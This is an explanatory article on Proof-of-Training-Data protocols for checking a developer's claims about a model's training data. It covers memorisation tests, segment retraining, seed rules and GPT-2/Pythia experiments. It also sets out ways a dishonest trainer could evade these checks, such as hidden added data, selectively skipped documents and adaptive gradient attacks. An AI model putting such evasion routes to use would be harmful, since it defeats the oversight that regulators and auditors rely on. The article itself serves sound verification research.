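# Heuristic and provable verification of AI training data: what test results can establish

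## Checking a developer's claim about its training data

Verifying AI training data means checking, from outside, a developer's claim about which data went into a model. Training data shape what a model can do, but nobody can read them off the finished model, which is a very long list of numbers. An auditor can question the model, but a developer can hide some of its abilities from this questioning. The auditor can also ask the developer for a list of the data, which the developer can falsify.

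In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) introduced the term Proof-of-Training-Data and formally defined it as any protocol that lets a developer convince an outside party of which data produced a given model. They also proposed some tests that take little compute and tried them on a few small language models. They presented the tests as a first proposal and did not claim that they were provably robust.

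### What a training run leaves behind

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time. At each step the developer's machines take a small batch of data and compute the loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions fall from the right answers. They then compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and move the weights the other way. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write the gradient step in its simplest form:

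new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss on the batch

An epoch is one full pass through the dataset. Developers never train on some of their data, called the validation set, so that they can see how the model does on unfamiliar material. They also save copies of the weights from time to time, called checkpoints. A segment is the training between two successive checkpoints, together with the data used in it. Large training runs produce checkpoints anyway, so checkpoints are convenient evidence.

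Suppose a developer trains a small language model for 18,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, giving 18 segments and, with the starting weights, 19 checkpoints. (The main experiment by Choi and colleagues used this schedule to train a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on roughly 490 million tokens, or word fragments, of web text per segment.) The developer declares ordinary web text for all 18 segments but omits a collection of code for breaking into computer systems that it also trained on during the seventh.

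The developer is the Prover. The Verifier is whoever checks the claim, perhaps a regulator, a customer or another government. The Prover hands over a training transcript: the data, their order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. The transcript can be false by omission even if everything in it is genuine. For example, *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public data trust, describes a developer who trains first on privately scraped data, then on the trust's data, and admits only to using the trust's data.

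In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) calls this kind of Prover a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography. It may gain from breaking the rules, but it will break them only if it can still appear compliant, so a high enough chance of detection will deter it.

### The formal requirement

Write D for the ordered dataset that the Prover really used, M for the settings, W for the final weights and J for the supporting evidence, here the checkpoints. The Verifier runs a procedure V that ends in "accept" or "reject". Choi and colleagues ask two things of it. For an honest transcript,

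Pr[V(D, M, J, W) = accept] ≥ 1 − δ1

and for every computationally feasible adversary that offers a false transcript (D′, M′, J′) for the same weights, with D′ different from D,

Pr[V(D′, M′, J′, W) = reject] ≥ 1 − δ2

Both δ1 and δ2 must lie far below one half. δ1 caps the rate of false alarms, in which the Verifier rejects an honest transcript, and δ2 caps the rate of misses, in which it accepts a false one. The randomness comes from hardware noise, the Verifier's random choice of what to inspect and, for misses, the adversary's own random choices.

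The Verifier must reject every false transcript from any feasible adversary at this rate, so the second line sets a worst-case requirement rather than an average over plausible cheats. If δ2 is 0.05, even the best lie that an adversary could feasibly construct gets through at most one time in twenty. A procedure that stops 999 known tricks but always lets a thousandth through fails the definition, however rare the thousandth may be. The definition also covers deceptions that nobody has thought of yet and deceptions built around the test itself, because the adversary's algorithm may contain the whole of V. A Verifier therefore gains nothing under this definition by keeping its methods secret.

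The first line is also harder to meet than it seems, because it applies to the whole transcript. If a check wrongly flags an honest segment one time in a hundred, and these errors are independent, about one honest 18-segment transcript in six will raise at least one alarm. The 2023 protocol reduces the effect of these false alarms by treating most alarms as a reason to retrain the segment and check it again.

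The definition is in one respect stricter than Choi and colleagues want, because D′ differs from D even if a single document is out of place. They aim to catch lies about a substantial fraction of the data, and they concede that any procedure that requires much less computation than training will almost certainly miss a lie about a few data points. Shavit's earlier definition of a related protocol, Proof-of-Training-Transcript, which also covers the training settings, tolerates small differences. It counts a transcript as false only if enough insertions and deletions separate it from the true one, or if its settings differ enough. Shavit also calls a protocol hard only relative to a stated amount of computing time available to the forger. Neither paper fixes these numbers, which matter for the Prover with the concealed code collection because a small collection could fall under the threshold.

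### Uniqueness and faithfulness

A Prover can go wrong in two different ways, and the preprint by Choi and colleagues names the condition that rules out each.

Faithfulness means that the reported checkpoints came from training on the reported data. The Prover in the example violates this in the seventh segment. Training on the declared web text alone, starting from the checkpoint before that segment, will not produce the checkpoint that the Prover reported after it.

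Uniqueness means that nobody can feasibly find a second dataset that would produce the same weights if the model were honestly trained on it. A dishonest Prover could try to violate this by finding an innocent training run that ends in the same weights as the real one. The simplest way is to claim that the final weights were the random starting point and that no training took place. A Verifier who repeats that "run" will get exactly the same weights. The protocol must therefore restrict which runs are acceptable, for instance by making the Prover derive its starting weights from a public procedure.

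Proof-of-Learning, an older idea, sets a weaker requirement than Proof-of-Training-Data. Jia and colleagues designed it for ownership disputes, in which a thief holds a copy of a model and claims to have trained it. They wanted forging a training record to take at least as much computation as honest training, and they assumed that the forger had no access to the random choices made in the original run. (Other researchers published attacks on the scheme in 2022.) Proof-of-Training-Data has to guard against the trainer, who has the true transcript and, as Shavit points out, may gladly use twice the original computation to hide a forbidden run. A forgery that takes twice as much computation as training therefore defeats Proof-of-Training-Data but not Proof-of-Learning. A valid Proof-of-Training-Data also serves as a Proof-of-Learning, because the size of the dataset shows how much computation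 was used.

### Why the Verifier does not repeat the whole run

The obvious check is to retrain the model from the transcript and compare the final weights, but this takes too much computing power to do routinely. Choi and colleagues note that a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power for its audits as all the developers combined. Confidentiality is another obstacle, since few developers want to hand over their data and weights. The practical proposals therefore involve repeating only a few segments of the training and checking the rest with methods that need less computation.

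Hardware noise is the other standard objection. Computers round the result of nearly every arithmetic operation, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which differs between chips. These small discrepancies then grow over a training run. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a result by Summers and Dinneen that changing one bit of the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. In 2023 Choi and colleagues assumed that no two runs end in identical weights, so they compared one segment at a time and allowed a tolerance. But a Verifier who accepts small differences will also miss any deception whose effect is equally small.

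That objection has weakened since. *OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes repeatability on one machine from bit-for-bit agreement across different chips, and its makers supply a tool for auditing any step of the model's pretraining on commodity hardware. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a frontier model, as deterministic from end to end. The same paper reports that forcing a constant order of addition when a model is answering queries reduces matrix-multiplication speed by about 20%. Still, noise now looks like a default that a developer can remove by accepting some loss of speed. Removing it eliminates the need for a tolerance but does not reduce the computation needed for a full re-run. It also does not establish uniqueness, because the transcript with the fake starting point would pass an exact re-run.

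### Hashes, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Hash functions and commitments are cryptographic tools that recur in this literature. A hash function reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same one. In a commitment, the Prover publishes the file's fingerprint first and reveals the file later, so it cannot swap the file in between. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes an early scheme in which the developer combines hashes of the data, the order of the data, the starting weights and the settings into one signed fingerprint. The scheme assumes that training is deterministic.

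A commitment proves when the Prover made a claim, but not that the claim is true. The Prover in the example can commit to its false list of data before the first step. A zero-knowledge proof of training would also convince the Verifier that the committed weights resulted from a stated computation on the committed data, without revealing the weights or the data. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), researchers are only beginning to formalise and prototype such proofs. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) judge the existing methods usually too slow to be practical. Choi and colleagues gave the same reason in 2023 for turning to heuristics.

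### What tests can support

A heuristic defence is a check based on observed patterns and on trials against known deceptions. A provable guarantee is a theorem that bounds an error rate for every case its assumptions allow. Liu and Sharma state provable guarantees for their protocol that the Verifier always accepts a valid honest record and that the chance of accepting a record with k or more invalid updates stays below a bound. These guarantees depend on assumptions, including that a cheater cannot break standard cryptography. Their fast implementation also assumes that the trainer cannot forge or alter an obfuscated program that runs alongside the training.

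When someone reports that a check "works", they may mean that honest runs pass, that the Verifier catches the deceptions on a particular list, or that it catches all feasible deceptions. Each claim is stronger than the one before.

Experiments can show how often a check wrongly rejects honest training under the conditions tested. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) calibrated a check on ten types of graphics processor by measuring how far gradients drift when different hardware repeats the same training. Under fixed conditions, the check wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest steps in every setting. When they applied a threshold from one dataset to another, the worst rate was 1.1%. That is still low, but it shows that a false-alarm rate measured in one set-up may not hold in another.

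Experiments can support the second claim too, with similar limits. If a test catches one particular deception in all twenty trials, its true miss rate for that deception could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

No number of trials can establish the third claim, because an experimenter can't draw a sample from all feasible deceptions, and the next one will come from somebody who has studied the test and looked for its gaps. The claim also needs an argument, typically that any successful forger would have to solve a problem that researchers believe to be infeasible. Choi and colleagues write that the theory of deep learning is too immature for them to pursue robustness against all adversaries, so they test against a range of specific attacks instead. They sketch an informal hardness argument for uniqueness and rely mainly on experiments for faithfulness. By their own account,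 the third claim is false for the 2023 protocol, because its tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a small number of segments. The lie in the 18-segment example is of this kind if the code collection is small enough.

Su and colleagues, an outside group, have since found another gap using an adaptive attack, in which the cheater knows the checking rule and designs its changes to satisfy it. The attack got past the 2023 memorisation tests, Proof-of-Learning and a third method in at least one setting each. I would infer little from this about how often the 2023 tests fail in their intended use, because the attack manipulates gradients during outsourced fine-tuning and doesn't conceal a dataset. The comparison also appears in a paper that promotes a rival method.

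A verification method can stop every attack it was tested against and still miss a new one. Su and colleagues' check stopped every attack they tried, but they aim to catch only deviations that leave a detectable trace in the gradients.

A Verifier may not need the third claim. Shavit suggests that it could keep a private stock of tests, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does not disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity. A Prover that must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests to expect may decide not to risk lying. This could deter a covert adversary while the tests stay secret, but it does not give the Verifier a value for δ2.

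## How the heuristic tests work

In the 2023 protocol, Choi and colleagues combine one expensive check, which repeats part of the training, with cheap checks that the Verifier can run on every segment. Most of the cheap checks only pick out segments that deserve repeating. The Verifier works through them in this order:

| Check | Consequence of a failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The last checkpoint equals the final weights | The transcript describes some other model | Direct comparison |
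| The starting weights match a hash of the dataset | Rejection | Theorem about an idealised hash function |
| The model remembers a segment's data better than random training data | A larger sample, then retraining or rejection | Theorem about coin tosses, plus a measured regularity |
| The estimated share of skipped data is small | Retraining | Algebra, plus an assumption about which data the Prover skips |
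| The validation loss changes smoothly | Retraining | Measured regularity |
| The weights move about as far as in neighbouring segments | Retraining | Measured regularity |
| Retraining the flagged segments, and a few random ones, gives the reported checkpoints | More repeats and further investigation | Measured regularity |

A pattern measured in some kinds of model is only known to hold for those kinds. An assumption about the Prover's behaviour is even weaker, because a dishonest Prover may have a reason to violate it.

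### Repeating a segment

To retrain segment i, the Verifier loads the checkpoint before it, Wᵢ₋₁, and trains on the declared data in the declared order with the declared settings. It then compares the result, Ŵᵢ, with the reported checkpoint, Wᵢ. The error is the gap between the two, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. If the reported and the repeated training each moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.5 units apart, the error is 0.05. The error can't exceed 2, which it reaches when the two movements are in exactly opposite directions. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, so later segments move the weights less. Dividing by the movement makes early and late segments comparable.

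A segment counts as reproducible if the error stays below a tolerance ε with probability greater than 1 − δ, where the randomness comes from hardware noise. Because a single repeat samples that noise only once, the Verifier can respond to a large error by retraining the segment several more times and checking whether the reported checkpoint lies well outside the cluster of repeats.

Jia and colleagues, who introduced this check for Proof-of-Learning, set the tolerance above the largest error measured across honest repeats and below the measured distance between two models that different people trained independently. Later attacks showed that it is hard to choose a safe value in that range.

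They also give a reason for repeating segments rather than the whole run. They prove that if every step adds independent noise from the same distribution, the uncertainty about where training ends (its entropy) grows in proportion to the number of steps. The number of plausible paths then grows exponentially. When they repeated the whole training of a small image classifier, the result was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model. Repeating a single step gave an error about a thousand times smaller.

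No theorem shows that honest repeats always end close to the reported checkpoint or that false segments always end far from it, so the check depends on measurements of both. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that this kind of partial re-running can verify practically every property of a training run, including the architecture and settings as well as the data, because the operator hands over the entire transcript.

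The Verifier can afford only a few repeats. Take a run of 144 segments, about as many as in the runs of Pythia, a family of open language models that Choi and colleagues also studied. Suppose that 5 of the segments are false and the Verifier retrains 10 at random. The chance that it misses all 5 is

(134 × 133 × 132 × 131 × 130) ÷ (144 × 143 × 142 × 141 × 140) ≈ 0.69

so it picks at least one false segment about 31% of the time. To raise this to 95%, it would have to retrain 64 segments, or 44% of the run. Widespread cheating is much easier to find. If half of the segments are false, ten random picks will include at least one of them more than 99.9% of the time.

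The arithmetic is exact, but picking a false segment helps only if repeating the training for that segment reveals that it is false. The Prover must also be unable to change its checkpoints after learning which segments the Verifier chose. Su and colleagues' protocol for outsourced training prevents this by making the trainer publish a commitment to its saved states before anyone draws the intervals to replay.

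The Prover with the concealed code collection has one false segment out of 18. If the Verifier chooses segments at random, its chance of picking the false one equals the share of segments it retrains. Retraining two would find it only 11% of the time, so the Verifier needs some way to narrow the search.

### Jumps in the weights and in the validation loss

Jia and colleagues reason that honest updates tend to be small, so their Verifier retrains the segments in which the weights moved furthest. Choi and colleagues' 2023 protocol instead compares each segment's movement, ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖, with that of its neighbours. A segment with a lot of undeclared data tends to move the weights further, and so does a transcript that jumps from one training run to another. The 2023 Verifier also looks for sudden changes in the mean validation loss. Choi and colleagues don't fix the thresholds for either check,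 because they depend on how many segments the Verifier can retrain.

A Prover could evade the distance check by adding the same proportion of undeclared data to every segment, because then no segment would stand out. The protocol therefore always repeats some randomly chosen segments to measure how far the declared data alone would have moved the weights.

The Prover can also try to evade detection by secretly replacing some of the declared documents with an equal number of undeclared ones. The segment then contains the normal amount of training, and its movement may look normal too. To catch this, the Verifier has to notice that some of the declared documents are missing.

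### Local memorisation and the skipped-data bound

A language model predicts text that it has just trained on slightly better than comparable text that it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues believed that they were the first to document the effect. They score a data point d at a checkpoint W by how much lower its loss is than the average loss on validation data:

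M(d, W) = mean validation loss at W − loss on d at W

(M stood for the training settings in the formal definition; from here on it stands for this score.) The change in the score over segment i is

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose that before a segment the mean validation loss is 3.30 and a difficult passage has a loss of 3.50, so M is −0.20. After the segment, the two losses are 3.25 and 3.35, so M is −0.10. The passage is still harder than average, but M has risen by 0.10, which is some evidence that the model has just trained on it. The change in M is more informative than M alone because it removes the effect of the passage's original difficulty.

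A single passage is weak evidence of whether the Prover trained on it, because the Δ values of trained and untrained passages overlap. The Verifier therefore samples many passages and estimates an upper bound on κ, the share of the segment that the Prover skipped. The estimate takes three steps.

1. The Verifier computes Δ for a sample of validation points and finds a cut-off with, say, the lowest 10% of them below it. The percentage is a free choice, but it should be well below 50%, and Choi and colleagues suggest trying several values to see whether the answer changes.
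2. It computes Δ for a sample of the segment's declared points and finds the fraction F that lies below the same cut-off.
3. It divides F by v, the fraction of validation points below the cut-off.

The derivation splits the declared points into those that the Prover skipped and those that it used. The model has never trained on the skipped points, so they should fall below the cut-off at the validation rate v. The points that the Prover used fall below it at some lower rate t. Together,

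F = κv + (1 − κ)t

Since t cannot be negative, F is at least κv, and therefore

κ ≤ F ÷ v = λ

If 2% of the declared points and 10% of the validation points fall below the cut-off, λ = 0.02 ÷ 0.10 = 0.2, so the Prover skipped at most a fifth of the segment.

It may equally have skipped nothing. Dividing the equation for F by v gives λ = κ + (1 − κ)t/v, so an honest segment in which 2% of the points happen to fall below the cut-off also has a λ of 0.2. A high λ is therefore a reason to retrain the segment, but it does not prove that data are missing. λ is closer to the true share when t/v is small, which happens when local memorisation is strong. If the model memorised nothing, t would equal v, and λ would be 1 for every segment, including honest ones.

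The inequality also depends on an assumption, namely that skipped points behave like validation points. Choi and colleagues obtain this by assuming that the Prover skips a random sample of the segment. The validation set is a random sample of the dataset, so the comparison is fair for a Prover who does skip at random. (For the full equation, the validation cut-off must also be the same as it would have been in an honest run. The inequality survives without this.)

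But a dishonest Prover can choose to skip documents that closely resemble others it keeps, because the model will improve on the skipped documents anyway. Suppose it skips half of a segment this way. If only 2% of the skipped documents fall below the cut-off, and none of the others do, F is 1% and λ is 0.1, although the true share is 0.5. I constructed this example from the formula rather than from a measured attack. A milder version of the problem appears in the published experiments. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the skipped points need not fall below the cut-off at exactly the validation rate, and that λ was below the true share in some of their GPT-2 results.

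Sampling error also makes λ uncertain. If the Verifier samples 100 declared points and finds 2 below the cut-off, the 95% confidence interval for the true fraction is about 0.2% to 7%, which puts λ between 0.02 and 0.7. The experiments used much larger samples. If a data point is a passage of 1,024 tokens, 1% of a segment in the main GPT-2 run is about 4,800 points, which reduces the uncertainty in λ from sampling the declared data to about ±0.04.

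None of this helps the Verifier find the concealed code collection itself. It can't compute a loss on documents that it doesn't have.

### The data-order test

The skipped-data bound compares declared data with data the model never saw. The data-order test compares one segment's data with training data from the whole run, to check that the model trained on that segment's data during the segment and not at some other time.

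The Verifier first estimates the median Δ across the whole training set for the checkpoint in question. It then draws points from the declared segment and counts how many lie above that median. If the declared order had nothing to do with the real one, each point would have an even chance of lying above it, like a fair coin landing heads. If 65 of 100 points lie above the median,

p = Pr(at least 65 heads in 100 fair tosses) ≈ 0.002

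This is a one-sided binomial test because only a high count favours the declared order, so a low p-value supports the Prover's claim. If the p-value is not low enough, the Verifier repeats the test on a larger sample, and if that fails too, it retrains the segment or rejects the transcript. The tail probability is mathematically proven for fair coins, but the finding that honest segments do better than a fair coin is empirical.

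The Verifier can also pool points from many checkpoints, so it needs only a few from each. Suppose it draws 10 points from each of 18 segments, and 117 of the 180 lie above their medians, again 65%. The p-value is below 0.0001. This is strong evidence for the order as a whole, but one wrong segment could easily go unnoticed among the other 17.

A p-value of 0.002 does not mean that the declared order is 99.8% likely to be true. It gives the chance of so high a count if the declared order were unrelated to the real one, and it leaves several other possibilities open:

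- **Skipped data.** Suppose that points lie above the median 80% of the time if the Prover trained on them in that segment, and 50% of the time if it skipped them. A Prover who skipped half of the segment would then expect 65 points in 100 above the median, the same result as in the example.
- **Undeclared data.** Liu and Sharma point out that a valid pattern of overfitting to the declared data does not rule out further, undeclared data, and they conclude that such methods have low detection rates for additions.
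- **Order within a segment.** The test can show only whether a point belongs to its assigned segment. The Prover must therefore save at least two checkpoints per epoch, since otherwise a segment would contain the entire dataset and there would be nothing to compare it with.
- **Error in the median.** The calculation treats the median as known, but the Verifier estimates it from a sample. If that sample has only 100 points, allowing for its error raises the p-value in the example from 0.002 to about 0.02.

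The test is therefore of limited use by itself. Its main purpose in the protocol is to support a rule about how the Prover must choose its data order.

### Deriving the starting weights and data order from the dataset

Under this rule the Prover cannot pick its starting weights or its data order freely. It computes a seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the data points, and ∘ joins the hashes end to end. The Prover chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. One public generator turns the seed into starting weights, and another turns it into an ordering of the data. The last part of that ordering becomes the validation set. A Verifier with the dataset, or just the hashes of the data points, can recompute all of this.

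Any change to the data changes the seed, which gives new starting weights and an unrelated data order. This rules out the transcript with the fake starting point. In the original Proof-of-Learning scheme, the Verifier applied a statistical test (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) to each layer to check whether the starting weights looked like draws from the claimed distribution. Choi and colleagues explain that such tests are loose enough for an attacker to choose a convenient starting point and still pass.

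The seed rule also makes attacks with artificial data harder. An attacker who knows the current weights can construct a batch, or reorder existing data, to push the next gradient step in a chosen direction. Under the seed rule, the attacker must fix the whole dataset before learning the starting weights or the data order, and so can't know what the weights will be when each batch is used. Choi and colleagues' preprint mentions one exception, which is data points that would produce the desired gradient at almost any weights the model might pass through. Nobody knew how to construct such points at the time.

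To argue that the seed is secure, the paper treats the hash function as a random oracle, an idealised function that returns an independent random answer for each new input. Under this assumption, a Prover who wants two datasets with similar starting weights or similar orders can do no better than guess and check, which takes exponential time for large models and datasets. Choi and colleagues concede that real hash functions are not random oracles and leave the choice of a more suitable cryptographic tool to later work.

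Guessing does work if there are few possible orderings. Ten documents have only about 3.6 million, and r alone can take about 4.3 billion values. The limit on r barely restricts the Prover, who can get a fresh seed by changing a comma. A developer who receives its data in instalments can compute a new seed for each one, but each instalment must therefore be large enough that nobody can search through its orderings. The method does not cover training in which the data are unknown in advance, such as reinforcement learning.

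The seed and the data-order test together support uniqueness. Suppose the Prover trained honestly on one dataset and now wants to declare another. The other dataset has its own seed, and so an unrelated data order, but the checkpoints show memorisation in the original order, and the data-order test should detect the mismatch. Choi and colleagues infer that the original is the only dataset anyone could feasibly find that would produce these checkpoints through honest training.

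A Prover who planned its lie before training is harder to catch. In the running example, the Prover can compute the seed from its declared web text, use the prescribed weights and order, and insert the code collection during the seventh segment. The seed and the order of the declared data will then both match. Choi and colleagues class this as a data-addition attack and rely on the distance check and retraining to detect it.

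### The symmetry argument for uniqueness

The Prover might also try many seeds, hoping that an honest run from one of them ends close to the weights it already has. Choi and colleagues sketch an informal argument that this would take an infeasible number of attempts.

It starts from a symmetry of neural networks. In a layer with b hidden units, one can reorder the units, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, and the network will compute exactly the same function. If the layer computes Bσ(Ax), where A and B are matrices of weights and σ acts on each unit separately, then for any reordering F

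BFᵀσ(FAx) = Bσ(Ax)

There are b! such reorderings, or about 10¹⁵⁸ for only 100 units. Each gives a different list of weights for the same function.

Gradient descent preserves this symmetry. If training on some data sequence turns the starting weights W₀ into the final weights W, then training on the same sequence from a reordered copy of W₀ produces W reordered in the same way. The usual random initialization methods are as likely to produce W₀ as any reordered copy of it, so W and its reordered copies are equally likely outcomes. The argument so far is exact for common training methods, apart from hardware noise.

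Now let T be the target weights, and suppose that the Prover needs to end within a distance r of them. Suppose also that a trained network has k reordered copies, all more than 2r apart. If one copy, X, lies within r of the target, any other copy, Y, must lie outside that range:

‖T − Y‖ ≥ ‖Y − X‖ − ‖T − X‖ > 2r − r = r

At most one of the k equally likely copies can be close enough, so a random start succeeds with probability at most about 1/k. If k grows faster than any polynomial in the number of weights, no feasible number of attempts will be enough.

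The weak point is the assumption that so many copies lie far apart. It fails for linear models, which have a single layer and no hidden units to reorder. With sufficiently varied data, their loss has one lowest point, and training ends near it from any starting weights. A Prover could alter the dataset slightly, use the new starting weights the seed rule requires, and still get almost the same model.

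Hidden units do not guarantee separation either. Choi and colleagues describe a two-layer network whose training labels are all zero and whose weights always end at zero. Reordering a list of zeros leaves it unchanged, so the network has b! symmetries but only one final state.

The argument therefore needs a non-degeneracy condition, under which reordered copies of the final weights lie far apart. Choi and colleagues leave open which assumptions would guarantee it. They cite experiments in which training large networks produced many different final weights, which makes the condition plausible for ordinary language models but does not prove it. A Verifier could test a particular model by reordering its final weights and measuring the distances between the copies, but it could try only a tiny fraction of the reorderings, so this would not prove the condition either. I find the argument fairly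 persuasive against a Prover who only searches through random seeds, but it does not apply to one who trains with the prescribed seed and adds undeclared data.

### Computing cost

Let α be the fraction of data points that the Verifier samples. For each segment it computes losses on the sampled declared points at two checkpoints, on a sample of validation points and on a sample of training points from the whole run. That makes four calculations on a fraction α of the data. Computing a loss takes about a third as much work as a training step, because training also has to compute the gradient. The total is

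4 × α × ⅓ = 4α/3

of the original training compute. With α at 1%, this comes to 1.3%, the figure that Choi and colleagues give for the cheap tests.

The count is slightly too low unless the Verifier keeps the same comparison points throughout the run. The data-order test uses the change in each point's score, which requires losses at two checkpoints for the comparison points too. A Verifier that reuses its points already has the earlier losses. If it draws new ones for every segment, it needs a fifth calculation, and the overhead rises to about 1.7%.

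The 1.3% figure for the statistical tests excludes hashing the dataset and retraining segments. Retraining a given share of the segments takes the same share of the original compute, so repeating 10 of 144 segments adds 6.9%, for a total of about 8.3%. In the 18-segment run, a single repeat adds 5.6%, several times the compute used by all the statistical tests. Since the protocol always includes some random repeats, a complete audit always takes more than 1.3%. False alarms add further compute because the Verifier must repeat each flagged segment.

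More frequent checkpoints reduce the computation needed to repeat each segment, but the Prover has to store more copies of the weights. The preprint suggests a way to limit that storage, intended for Verifiers who lack the hardware to repeat even one segment. The Prover would retrain a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints at closer intervals. The Verifier would then apply the protocol to those shorter segments, and the process would repeat until the segments were short enough for the Verifier to retrain.

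## Controlled tests on language models

Researchers have tried these checks on language models whose training they controlled or had full records of. They falsified some transcripts and looked for changes in the measurements. Because they knew which segments were false, they could tell whether an alarm was justified. Choi and colleagues did this with two model families in 2023, and a French group tried a different check on four more models in 2025.

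### The models and their training

The main 2023 experiments used the 18-segment GPT-2 run already mentioned. Choi and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The 18,000 steps covered about 8.8 billion tokens, just under one epoch. The learning rate rose to 0.0006 over the first 2,000 steps, then fell to a tenth of that by the end.

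Choi and colleagues also examined three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, all trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile, a large collection of text and code. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published the Pythia checkpoints together with the exact order of the training data, so an outsider can carry out a Verifier's calculations on them. For each model, Choi and colleagues selected blocks of 19 checkpoints from the start, middle and end of training. Their memorisation results include all three stages for the 70M model, but only the middle and end for the 1B model and only the middle for the 410M model.

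### Local memorisation in honest runs

The low-compute tests depend on local memorisation occurring in honest training. To check for it in the GPT-2 run, Choi and colleagues computed the average memorisation score of each segment's data at every checkpoint. The score peaked at the checkpoint immediately after the segment and then gradually declined. The pattern was even clearer in Δ, the change in the score from one checkpoint to the next.

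Most of the individual data points in a segment lay above the median Δ at the matching checkpoint, and unusually few lay in the lowest 10%. The averages therefore did not come from a few strongly memorised passages alone, which a Verifier who samples only 1% of the data could miss. The data-order test relies on the high share of points above the median, and the skipped-data bound relies on the low share in the lowest 10%. The effect was weakest at the first checkpoint, when the learning rate was still rising. There the correct segment had only a slightly larger share of points above the median than the other segments.

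Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 twice more to test how far the pattern depended on the original set-up. In one run, they used a different random data order and concluded from the scores that the effect follows the order in which the model sees the data. This makes it unlikely that the pattern arose because some segments contained easier text. In the other run, they trained for two epochs and reshuffled the data in between. Local memorisation appeared in both epochs, even though the model had already seen all the data once before the second.

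The Pythia checkpoints from the middle of training showed the same pattern, which was clearer in larger models. Choi and colleagues could see it in the 1B model even when they sampled only 0.1% of the data.

The results were worse late in the training of the 70M model. Over its last 18 checkpoints, the Δ values for data the model had just trained on overlapped closely with those for validation data. With small samples, fewer segments had their highest score at the correct checkpoint. Choi and colleagues connect the weaker results to the falling learning rate. The 1B model still showed a clear effect at its last few checkpoints.

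A Verifier auditing a model like Pythia 70M would therefore probably have to retrain honest segments near the end of the run. This would not necessarily lead to a false accusation against the Prover, but it would use much of the compute that the heuristic tests were meant to save.

### Simulated violations

The table lists the false transcripts that Choi and colleagues constructed. "Seeds" means the number of repeats with different random choices.

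| Test condition | Models | Seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two training runs joined after the 9th checkpoint | GPT-2 | Not stated | The weights jump at the join, and memorisation of earlier segments stops there |
| Artificial checkpoints interpolated between two real ones | GPT-2, Pythia 1B | Not stated | The artificial checkpoints fail the memorisation test, but the validation loss looks normal |
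| One segment with 50% extra web text or 5% extra code | GPT-2 | 4 | No change in the memorisation test; the weights move further, and retraining gives a different checkpoint |
| One segment with 1/32 extra text from the same source | Pythia 70M | 5 | Retraining gives a different checkpoint; the weight movement stands out in the middle of training |
| One segment with 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of its data skipped | GPT-2 | 20 | The skipped-data bound is low for honest segments and higher even with 5% skipped |

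"Detected" here means that the measurements for false and honest segments were visibly different. These results do not include detection rates. In the retraining tests, for example, Choi and colleagues plotted the error for false segments beside the error for honest repeats, and suggested using the honest errors to guide the choice of tolerance. They did not fix a tolerance beforehand and count how many transcripts it rejected.

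#### Joined runs and interpolated checkpoints

In the first test, the transcript switched from one GPT-2 run to another, so the final model could have trained on data that appeared nowhere in the transcript. The distance between the two checkpoints at the join was far larger than the usual movement over a segment.

The memorisation scores gave a second sign that didn't require retraining. A real checkpoint still shows some memorisation of several earlier segments. At the join, this memorisation stopped abruptly because the second model had not been through the first model's recent training. Choi and colleagues used all of the training data for this plot to make the pattern clear. Neither the core protocol nor the 1.3% overhead estimate includes the comparison with older segments.

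For the second test, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to its fifth checkpoint, then filled the rest of the transcript with weighted averages of that checkpoint and a final one. This replaced one large jump in the weights with several smaller ones. The validation loss matched the curve from honest training, so checking it did not detect the substitution. But training had not produced the averaged checkpoints, and they lacked the usual peak in memorisation for their declared segments. A 1% sample was enough to show this. They got the same result with Pythia 1B, interpolating between the 67th and 80th checkpoints.

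This was the memorisation test's most convincing success, because it detected a deception that another check had missed, on two models and with little data. It shows that the test can recognise checkpoints that did not come from training. It does not establish whether the test can detect a Prover who trains on the declared data and adds something else.

#### Added data

Choi and colleagues added data to the 1st, 10th or 18th segment of the GPT-2 run, one segment at a time. They added either 50% more OpenWebText (about 246 million tokens) or GitHub code amounting to 5% of the segment (about 25 million tokens).

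As expected, the memorisation test showed no difference in either condition, even with 50% extra data. The evidence came from the weights, which changed more during the altered segments than during neighbouring ones. Retraining on only the declared data also produced noticeably different final weights.

The code condition closely resembles the running example. If the concealed code collection made up about 5% of its segment and the rest was ordinary web text, the GPT-2 results suggest that the weights would move suspiciously far and that retraining would confirm the problem, even though the extra code would be only 0.3% of all the tokens in the run.

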